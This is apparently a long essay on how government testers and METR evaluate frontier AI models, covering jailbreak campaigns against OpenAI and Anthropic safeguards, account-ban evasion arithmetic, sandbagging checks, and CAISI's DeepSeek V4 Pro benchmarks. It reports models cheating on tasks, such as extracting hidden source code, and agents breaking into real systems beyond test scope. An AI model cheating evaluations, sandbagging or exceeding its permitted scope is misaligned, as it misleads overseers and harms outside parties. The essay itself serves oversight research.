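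Other evidence in the card is only partly reassuring. OpenAI also hired outside experts to attack the cyber safeguards, and it says that the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks "from these campaigns", a phrase that doesn't cover UK AISI's jailbreak. OpenAI doesn't report in the card that it reran UK AISI's attack, though it may well have done so, since it rebuilt the defenses because of that attack. A rerun would have tested only the attack as UK AISI wrote it, not the variants that UK AISI would presumably have tried next.

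Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), concluded that "all we have to rely on is OpenAI's word". He granted that the new safeguards might be robust and that account bans add protection. But he objected that a company could release such a model before a capable outside tester had confirmed the fix, and that no rule required the company to listen to the tester.

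I think that complaint is fair, and GPT-5.5 was not the first case. When ChatGPT Agent launched, OpenAI had patched the seven universal attacks but had not yet shared the updated system with UK AISI. When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI was still patching the jailbreak that beat every layer. So all three system cards describe a release whose latest repair UK AISI had not yet confirmed. This mattered less in 2025 because the cycle continued and UK AISI could attack the repaired system later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, includes a section on UK AISI's safeguard testing, and OpenAI says in the card's introduction that it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them. Those retests are useful, but they are not equivalent to retests by the people who found the flaws.

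CAISI also tested GPT-5.5 before release, but the system card reports only CAISI's capability tests. OpenAI gave CAISI a version close to the launch version and another that refused fewer requests. On cyber tasks, CAISI's experts used the first version and switched to the second when the first refused. They found a marginal increase in capability over an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. In biology, CAISI found no broad increase in capabilities relevant to national security compared with the unguarded version of GPT-5.

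SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters off, but it seems not to have had a version trained to refuse less. On one set of agent tasks, the model refused so often that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions.

### How much the results reveal about real attackers

OpenAI acknowledged the main weakness of the 2025 tests as evidence, writing that real attackers would not have the monitor's reasoning, the design details or accounts exempt from bans, and that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for them to reach. It also reported UK AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Late in the testing, a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concluded that monitoring would probably catch attackers while they were still experimenting,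 and that a ban would follow.

The favorable view appears in OpenAI's post, not in UK AISI's own statement. The institute referred readers to that post, so it presumably did not object to the wording. But it did not publish the hours, the number of flags or a list of what remained open, so readers cannot check how much stronger "substantially" means.

The argument about bans also has a gap, because OpenAI switched off bans for UK AISI. The teams observed the flags, but the ban is a prediction based on OpenAI's enforcement thresholds. OpenAI tested enforcement separately by sending two days of traffic from its own hired red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) through the review process. Every active red-teamer ended up in the high-risk queue and lost their account. That is encouraging, but the red-teamers were openly trying to extract dangerous biological information,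 and the test could not show how well reviewers pick out a careful attacker among millions of ordinary users.

If developing an attack sets off 300 flags and OpenAI bans an account after 10, the attacker needs 30 accounts. This is a serious nuisance for one person, and OpenAI says it takes measures against people who return under new accounts. For an organized group it may be only a minor obstacle. More importantly, the flags come during development. Someone who receives a finished jailbreak that evades the whole system may set off very few, so bans protect much better against the attack's inventor than against the people the inventor shares it with.

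The gap between testers and outsiders is also limited reassurance because UK AISI is a small team and the public is enormous. If one attacker in 1,000 could find a way through, and 5,000 tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be more than 99%. Outside participants on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts on GPT-5 and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58, and that the other two were grading errors. This is good evidence for the monitor against a crowd without inside information, though 60 examples can't rule out a rare success.

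Automation may also make expert hours a less useful measure of a safeguard's strength. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers obtain similar tools, a safeguard that takes an expert many hours to break by hand may take them much less time.

The six-hour result on GPT-5.5 is harder to interpret than the 2025 results. The system card doesn't specify whether the testers could see the monitor's reasoning or had read the policy, or whether bans were active. If they had the same help as in 2025, an outsider might have needed far longer than six hours. Either way, the testers beat the safeguards on every query, and OpenAI changed the safeguards in response.

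### Who decides what counts as misuse

In 2025, UK AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies". OpenAI supplied the queries for the government tests of ChatGPT Agent and for the cyber test of GPT-5.5.

The biological policy sorts content into categories. Help with turning biology into a weapon is always forbidden. The model may discuss "high risk dual use" work, such as modifying or growing a self-replicating agent, but without detailed, usable instructions. General science is allowed. The monitor classifies each answer by these categories, so if OpenAI draws a line in the wrong place, the monitor can classify every answer correctly and still allow a dangerous one. A test that uses OpenAI's queries and categories would not detect the mistake.

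For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had 16 of its own red-teamers, all with relevant doctorates, submit conversations they thought were unsafe or worth reviewing. Of 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says that in each case it either patched the system or decided on review that the content was allowed, but it doesn't say how many cases it handled each way. Some of the allowed ones may have been false alarms from a crude scoring rubric, but OpenAI was the only judge. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI acknowledged that its policy boundaries may conflict with expert assessments and that some high-risk content might get through as a result. It considered the risk small enough because the policy errs toward refusing too much.

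UK AISI had the policy text and biosecurity experts on its team, so it was in a position to object to the policy. OpenAI lists repairs to the product, the classifiers and the enforcement of the policy, but mentions no change to the policy itself. The institute may have had no objections, or it may have raised them elsewhere.

A developer has good reasons to supply the queries. A tester has to know what the filter is meant to block before it can call an answer a failure. If UK AISI had written all its own questions, some apparent jailbreaks would have been disagreements about the policy, and the two teams might have spent their weekly meetings on those. Lists of dangerous questions are also sensitive, and experts need a long time to write good ones.

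The choice of queries also matters less when the safeguards fail. OpenAI presumably chose the queries it most wanted its safeguards to block, so an attack that succeeds on all of them is strong evidence against the safeguards. If UK AISI had failed on the same queries, that would have been much weaker evidence for them, because OpenAI might have prepared its filters best for exactly those requests. The simplest remedy would be for the tester to add some questions of its own and not show them to the developer beforehand, as UK AISI already does with its private question sets for capability tests. OpenAI's other biological campaigns for GPT-5.5 were a partial step toward this, since outside experts wrote some of the scoring rubrics, but the testing still mapped those rubrics onto OpenAI's categories.

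The definition is even less settled in cybersecurity, because defenders and criminals often ask for the same thing. OpenAI consulted advisers on where its GPT-5.5 safeguards might hinder legitimate security work, and they urged it to keep many kinds of authorized vulnerability research available. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI said that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and that they would sometimes hinder harmless users. A large part of that change probably reflects a more cautious policy as well as better detection. Reports of safeguard results therefore need to state the policy they were measured against, and the GPT-5.5 card doesn't even give the number of queries.

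### Anthropic's account of the same kind of work

Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) on the same day as OpenAI's account. It describes tests on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that detect and block jailbreaks. The two companies gave the testers similar resources.

| What the testers got | OpenAI's biological safeguards | Anthropic's classifiers |
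|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before release | Prototypes | Several early versions, then newer ones |
| Unprotected models | Variants with certain guardrails removed | A range from fully unprotected to fully protected |
| Rules on forbidden content | Internal policy guidance | Specific prohibited requests and evaluation criteria |
| View inside the filter | The monitor's written reasoning | Live classifier scores |
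| Known weaknesses | Not mentioned | Documented vulnerabilities and safeguards reports |
| Account bans | Switched off | Not mentioned |
| Contact | About weekly | Daily at critical times |

The biggest difference is who received this deeper access. Anthropic says both CAISI and UK AISI had it. OpenAI gave both bodies prototypes of the agent's safeguards, but it names only UK AISI as having the monitor's reasoning and the policy text. Anthropic also handed over its records of known vulnerabilities, which spares testers from finding old problems again but may steer them toward the kinds of weakness the company already knows about.

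The government teams found weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers both before and after release. One universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards rather than patch a single flaw. That is probably the best evidence in either company's account that a friendly arrangement can still produce unwelcome findings, because a company wouldn't undertake an expensive redesign just to look cooperative. UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also suggest that working closely with the developer didn't make the testers lenient.

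Anthropic also described an automated attack system that had recently produced another universal jailbreak, which it was still using to improve its defenses. It gave no count of vulnerabilities and no repair times, and it didn't separate CAISI's findings from UK AISI's. It also didn't warn, as OpenAI did, that real attackers would lack the testers' advantages, though that warning applies at least as well to testers who could watch a classifier's score change as they worked. Neither company published the hours behind its results, so an outsider could not tell from the two accounts whose safeguards were harder to break.

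## Developer statements that testers cannot check: METR's reports on OpenAI and Anthropic

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, outsiders had only the company's word that its last repair worked. A whole risk assessment can depend on such statements, and METR, the Berkeley nonprofit that tested o1, provides the best record of how much. It publishes what a developer told it and how far its conclusion rests on that. Its work is relevant to government testing also because it partners with UK AISI, belongs to NIST's AI safety consortium and gives technical help to the European AI Office. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and free tokens.

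The government documents described so far are less explicit. Neither the joint reports on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor UK AISI's 2025 statement on safeguards links a particular conclusion to a particular developer statement.

UK AISI has published its own account of an incident for which it held the evidence. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of one of its cyber tests in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In October it published a further report alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so readers can compare the two.

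### From a test score to a low-risk conclusion

In 2025 METR evaluated GPT-5 and then the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two dangers. One was that AI would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other was "rogue replication", in which a model gets and keeps the resources it needs to run without human control.

For GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI a list of questions, which METR called an assurance checklist. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. METR concluded that further development would probably not create either danger, provided the next step was no bigger than the one from o3 to GPT-5.

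METR used the same approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and published the argument in more detail. It has four steps:

1. Measure the model. METR has estimates of how long people need for each of 170 software tasks. It runs the model on them and fits a curve of success against human time. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. For this model it was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 75 to 350 minutes. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes.
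2. Check that the score is not far too low, either because the setup was poor or because the model was sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose.
3. Project the trend six months ahead. METR assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before release, and took the 97.5th percentile of its projections. This gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR settled on 20 hours as a safe upper bound.
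4. Compare the bound with the dangers. METR judged that models which still fail at least half the time on tasks longer than 20 hours are too unreliable for either one.

METR concluded that the overall risk of an AI takeover from models on this trend was very low for the next six months, with an explicit exception for a sudden break in the trend.

### What OpenAI asserted

METR published summaries of OpenAI's statements next to the assumptions they supported. METR assumed the statements were true without verifying them. The last column below follows from METR's argument but is not in its report.

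| Subject | What OpenAI told METR | What fails if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Expected capabilities | The measured abilities fit the trend in effective training compute. OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's core results. It also shared confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour bound. | Steps 1 and 3: the model may be further along than it looks, and the projection may start too low or rise too slowly. |
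| Training pressures | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities. It had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It saw no particular reason to think the written reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume. | Step 2: the model may have underperformed on purpose, and its written reasoning may not reveal this. |
| Elicitation | OpenAI had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. | Step 1: the 2 hours 42 minutes may be well below what OpenAI's own staff could get. |
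| Affordances (what the model can reach and do inside the company) | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and gave it no security-critical functions without some human oversight. | The evidence itself: the model may have had a chance to tamper with tests or records that OpenAI used in answering. |

The elicitation statement covers only techniques that help "drastically". METR's worst-case projection of about 13.4 hours reaches the 20-hour bound if the true horizon is one and a half times the measured one, and a company might honestly leave out a tool that adds 50%. The argument as written would no longer cover a model past 20 hours, though passing that bound would not make the model dangerous, since METR considers that level below what its threat models require. METR tried OpenAI's Codex harness, which did worse than its own, but it could not try tools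 it did not know about.

The 60-day assumption also depends on OpenAI. METR chose it before OpenAI had shared anything on the subject, and later received confidential information that made it more confident in the bound. Suppose the internal lead had been 180 days, which would add about four months of growth. On the faster of the two trends METR considers, horizons double every four months, so the worst-case horizon would be nearly 27 hours. METR presumably knows whether the lead was anything like that long, but readers have to trust its judgment.

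The statements about training are harder to replace with a test. METR manually reviewed 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning and also ran a monitor built on GPT-5 on 51 of them. The monitor flagged seven runs for sandbagging, but staff judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier trial, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. However, a model trained to keep thoughts of sandbagging out of its reasoning would also produce transcripts with no sign of it, so the check depends on OpenAI's statement that it had not trained the model this way.

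One of the statements, as METR summarized it, is about the reasoning of GPT-5, not that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model being evaluated. The wording may be left over from the earlier evaluation.

METR also had evidence against sandbagging that did not come from OpenAI. The model's 80% time horizon was only about 30 minutes, and METR doubted that a model so unreliable could carry out a sophisticated deception without leaving traces. The model also failed all five attempts at each of two long projects that METR scored by hand, as GPT-5 had. So a false statement about training would weaken step 2 but not invalidate it. METR acknowledged that its evidence here was weak.

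The affordance statements matter less for this conclusion because METR had decided not to assess the risk that a model sabotages work inside its own developer, and covered only tampering with evidence. But if a model did help run OpenAI's internal evaluations, "we know of no contradicting evidence" would be a weaker assurance, even if the company was completely honest.

OpenAI had little time to answer METR's checklist, which METR sent on November 5, and replied to the most critical parts by November 10. On November 12, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally rerun its tests. The published results come from tests run after that notice unless METR marks them as belonging to an earlier version. METR probably could not have discovered the problem on its own, and the notice improved the measurement.

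### Who approves the report

METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was to check for confidential information, and that METR didn't change any conclusions, takeaways or tone because of it. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

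OpenAI supplied the statements in the table of assertions, METR could not check them, and OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing a risk conclusion that rested on them. Nothing in METR's account suggests that OpenAI used this power, and METR may have had to accept this arrangement to get any answers. Still, a reader of a favorable report under these terms can't be sure that an unfavorable one would have been published.

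The same terms applied when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and by then its own measurement had become much less useful. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its ReAct harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
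|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and from benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI's scores were now part of the main argument, whereas in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation they had been a cross-check on a number METR trusted.

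METR was also somewhat reassured by incidents of misbehavior inside OpenAI that the company had disclosed to it, reasoning that if OpenAI catches and reports crude deception, it would probably catch worse. That inference depends on OpenAI having reported a fair sample of incidents, and METR wrote that a pre-release test cannot validate this sort of thing because that requires deep access to internal systems.

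### Reading Anthropic's internal documents

METR came closer to that access in its reviews of Anthropic. Anthropic writes reports arguing that the risk from its models is low, and METR reads fuller versions than the public gets. In the first review, METR (2025) followed up on Anthropic's arguments and obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several revisions. In spring 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and expected Anthropic to update the public version.

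Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of its models automating research and development with catastrophic results. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion, and again expected a revised public version. Anthropic had relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR says it had some of this evidence but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public report.

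The two most recent rounds concern Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, and METR worked under very different conditions in each.

| | October 20: misalignment | November 5: research speed |
|---|---|---|
| What METR worked from | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Eleven weeks at the company, about 15 interviews, internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | Veto publication or redact any part | Redact non-public information |
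| What Anthropic did | No redactions; minor changes of wording and method | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

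The non-public examples Anthropic supplied made METR less confident in one of the company's claims, whereas with the OpenAI checklist, non-public statements made METR more confident in a reassuring result. This may be partly because testers can examine an example of a monitor missing something and interpret it differently from the company, but can only accept or doubt a summary sentence such as "our monitoring works well". Anthropic also deserves some credit, since it could have vetoed the review.

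Anthropic announced the deeper arrangement on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A METR team would get access like an employee's and publish its results. Anthropic argued that some evidence is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so outsiders should see it on the public's behalf and report "evidence and reasoned conclusions".

METR's main finding from that work was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the figures that METR could publish. On Anthropic's version of a benchmark index, progress since October 2025 ran at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4 times. METR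 guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI, and would not have been surprised if the overall speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times.

Readers can dispute the benchmark figures, but most of the evidence that persuaded METR is redacted. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is stronger here than for most subjects, because explaining why a company's research has sped up partly shows others how to do the same. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the finding, but they can see from the table how much of the evidence is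 uncheckable, which a conventional approval clause does not provide for.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an OpenAI security incident, had argued in September for a higher standard. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that outsiders may have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but should not have to trust its scientific judgment. Publishing the evidence also lets people tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. She accepted that redactions would prevent perfect transparency. The November assessment falls well short of her standard, mostly because of Anthropic's redactions, and it would be hard to tell from the published text alone whether METR weighed the hidden evidence well.

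Even so, METR's reading of the private documents corrected something Anthropic had told the public. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's public August report put the effect of AI on its research at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators there, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording implied a figure further below two than the private ones did, though it was not false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it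 plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Preparing documents for an outsider can also correct the developer's own knowledge. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cyber tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the scan had missed, which included a fourth case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. If METR had asked in a July questionnaire how many incidents there had been, Anthropic could have answered "three" in good faith.

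### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

All of this depends on employees being willing to talk to evaluators, which a dispute at OpenAI put in doubt in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled information, and made the letter public on October 8.

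OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News reported. It called the matter a breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not give more specific reasons.

Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI itself had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes Korbak as saying that "talking to METR" was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let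 outside safety monitors into the company.

The public record doesn't settle who is right. A company that shares secrets with an evaluator under a contract has a legitimate interest in how its staff share them, and Korbak's account fits either a real violation of procedure or a pretext. But the effect on other employees may be much the same either way. METR needs employees to answer its checklists, and its work at Anthropic included about fifteen interviews. Staff who don't know which message to an evaluator might get them fired will probably volunteer less and stick to written answers that the legal department has seen. An evaluator would then get more statements like those in OpenAI's 2025 table, and fewer examples like the ones that changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring.

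## CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from public weights and documentation

A tester that can download a model does not need a contract with the developer or interviews with its employees. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its V4 Pro model, and in April 2026 CAISI ran the model on Nvidia processors in the cloud. In results published on May 1, CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best US models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months.

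CAISI still relied on DeepSeek's instructions for running V4 Pro and used one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had followed them correctly.

### The settings that came with the weights

Running a model from its weights requires software that loads them and controls how the model generates text. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended value for each setting below. The last column gives the usual effect of a bad value.

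| Setting | What it controls | What a bad value can do |
|---|---|---|
| Context length | How much text the model can take in at once | Long attempts lose their beginning |
| Maximum output | How long one reply may be | The reply stops before the answer |
| Temperature and top_p | How random the choice of each word is | The text becomes erratic or repetitive |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | The model answers in the wrong form or misjudges its role |
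| Thinking level | How long the model reasons before it answers | Hard problems get too little thought |
| Preserving internal reasoning | Whether the model sees its earlier reasoning on later turns | An agent loses track of its own plan |

These recommendations are easier to trust than the statements METR received from OpenAI, because a tester can try other values and compare scores. DeepSeek also has a reason to recommend settings that work, since customers will judge the model by how it performs with them. But the recommendations are for general use, and nobody has shown that they are the best settings for breaking into a server. CAISI does not report trying alternatives on V4 Pro.

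CAISI did report one such comparison two months later, in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a model from another Chinese company. Z.ai supplies a three-line prompt for maths problems that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI used the prompt and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. All five models in the assessment scored between 95% and 100% on the maths sets, so without the prompt GLM-5.2 could have ranked last in maths instead of level with the leaders.

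### What a reproduced score can detect

CAISI tested V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in how it was running the model. V4 Pro got 90%, and CAISI thereby reproduced DeepSeek's published score. GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written by PhD-level experts. It includes only questions that the experts answer correctly and most non-experts get wrong.

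The check works because a model that is set up wrongly rarely scores as well as one that is set up correctly. If CAISI had loaded the weights wrongly, switched off the reasoning or cut replies short, the model would probably have missed many questions that it answered correctly in DeepSeek's own tests. CAISI used the same method for GLM-5.2. It had served a compressed (FP8) version of that model because Z.ai seemed to serve the same version to customers. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a maths competition, partly to confirm that the compression had done no significant harm.

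The check cannot detect a small fault. The standard error on CAISI's GPQA-Diamond score for V4 Pro was 2.1 points, so a mistake that lowered the score by two or three points would look like chance. The check also does not test whether DeepSeek's figure reflects real ability, because a model that had seen the questions in training would score equally too high in DeepSeek's and CAISI's tests.

The check's most important limit is that each GPQA question takes a single reply, with no tool calls and no earlier turns to remember. A harness that drops the model's reasoning between turns would therefore pass the check, but an agent working through a hundred turns in the same harness could fail badly.

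Something very similar happened when the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in October 2026. It used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and scores the attack code it writes from 0 to 16. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), GLM-5.3 first averaged 0.61, far below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

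The institute's staff went through the logs. On 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that submits code for scoring, and the logs contained its reasoning for only 6.4% of the exchanges. They changed three settings at once:

- whether the harness sent the model's past reasoning back to it
- whether the harness kept the reasoning it received in the context
- whether the harness explicitly requested the reasoning mode

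GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 5.22. The institute could not tell how much each change had contributed. GPQA-Diamond might have exposed a fault in the reasoning mode, but a fault in either of the other two settings would not have affected the score.

The Japanese testers looked for a fault because GLM-5.3 first scored almost four-fifths lower than its predecessor, an implausible drop for a successor model. If the faulty settings had lowered its score by only a third, the result would have looked like ordinary progress and the institute might well have published it. CAISI's agent scores for V4 Pro look plausible, but they could still look plausible if a moderate fault had affected them. The risk is probably lower for CAISI because it took the setting for preserving reasoning from DeepSeek, but the GPQA check does not show that the setting worked in the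 agent harness.

A check suited to agent work would reproduce one of the developer's agent scores in the developer's harness before the tester switched to its own. That takes more effort, and the developer must have published the harness or described it well enough for the tester to rebuild it.

### What CAISI decided for itself

DeepSeek had no part in choosing the tasks. CAISI committed in advance to nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Most models lead on some benchmark, so a tester who sees the scores first can pick benchmarks that support almost any conclusion. A company choosing results for its launch has an interest in doing that.

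Two of the nine benchmarks were not public. CAISI built one, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language and is scored on hidden tests. The other was a set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation calls this set "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the tasks. DeepSeek is very unlikely to have trained on PortBench and probably did not train on the puzzles.

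CAISI also gave every model the same agent, the basic ReAct loop that comes with UK AISI's Inspect software, and the same budget. It measured the budget in weighted tokens, which the GLM-5.2 assessment defines. Output tokens count in full. Each input token counts 2% every time the harness sends it, plus 23% the first time. The limit was 1 million weighted tokens per attempt on PortBench and the cyber tasks, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, the software engineering set.

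In the earlier example, the agent's record grows by 2,000 tokens a turn. If the model writes 500 of those and its tools return the other 1,500, then after 100 turns the model's text counts as 50,000 weighted tokens, the new input as 34,500 and the roughly 10 million resent tokens as 200,000. The attempt has used about 285,000 of its million weighted tokens, and it will run out at around turn 200. Because resent tokens use most of the budget, a harness with compaction could get many more turns from it.

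At DeepSeek's prices, those 200 turns would cost about $1.50. Any plausible attacker could afford much more, so the agent scores are lower bounds on what V4 Pro could do for them. CAISI also compared V4 Pro's costs with those of its nearest US equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on seven benchmarks, counting only tasks that both models solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five.

### Results

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
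|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Three maths sets | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |
| Overall ability score | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

On DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's suite, it scored close to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

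V4 Pro was near the top in maths and science and far behind in hacking, PortBench and the ARC puzzles. There are at least three possible reasons. DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro on material close to the public benchmarks, which would raise its scores on them. CAISI's plain harness may have lowered its scores on agent tasks. Or V4 Pro may be weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar problems.

CAISI lists agent budgets only for PortBench, SWE-Bench Verified and the cyber tasks, so it apparently asked the ARC puzzles as plain questions. If so, the harness cannot explain why V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on them. Secrecy of the tasks is not the whole explanation either, because V4 Pro did worst of all on the cyber tasks, which come from a public training site run by Arizona State University. A real weakness on harder, less familiar problems fits all three of the large gaps, although the harness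 and task secrecy could still have widened them.

The 32% on the cyber tasks is partly an estimate. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 challenges and estimated its results on the rest with the same statistical model that produced the ability scores.

### The item response model

CAISI ranked the models using item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates both students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treated AI models as the students and tasks as the questions. Averaging nine percentages would be a poor way to rank models, because a point on an easy maths set would count the same as a point on a hard hacking set.

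It used the simplest version, which has one parameter per question:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model succeeds at a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, p is one half.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, which equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels. Using the formula therefore means assuming that a stronger model's odds of success are higher than a weaker model's by the same factor on every task.

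CAISI fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each of the five domains equal weight, and then converted θ to a scale on which 200 points multiply the odds by three. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800:

1260 − 800 = 460 points
460 ÷ 200 = 2.3
3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were therefore about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has a 20% chance of solving a task, its odds are 0.25 and GPT-5.5's are about 3.1, or a 76% chance. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

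Each score has an error margin of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap is between about 420 and 500 points, or a factor of 10 to 16 in the odds. The threefold figure also seems to be rounded, because CAISI's later assessments describe the scale as a tenfold change in odds for every 400 points, which makes 460 points a factor of about 14.

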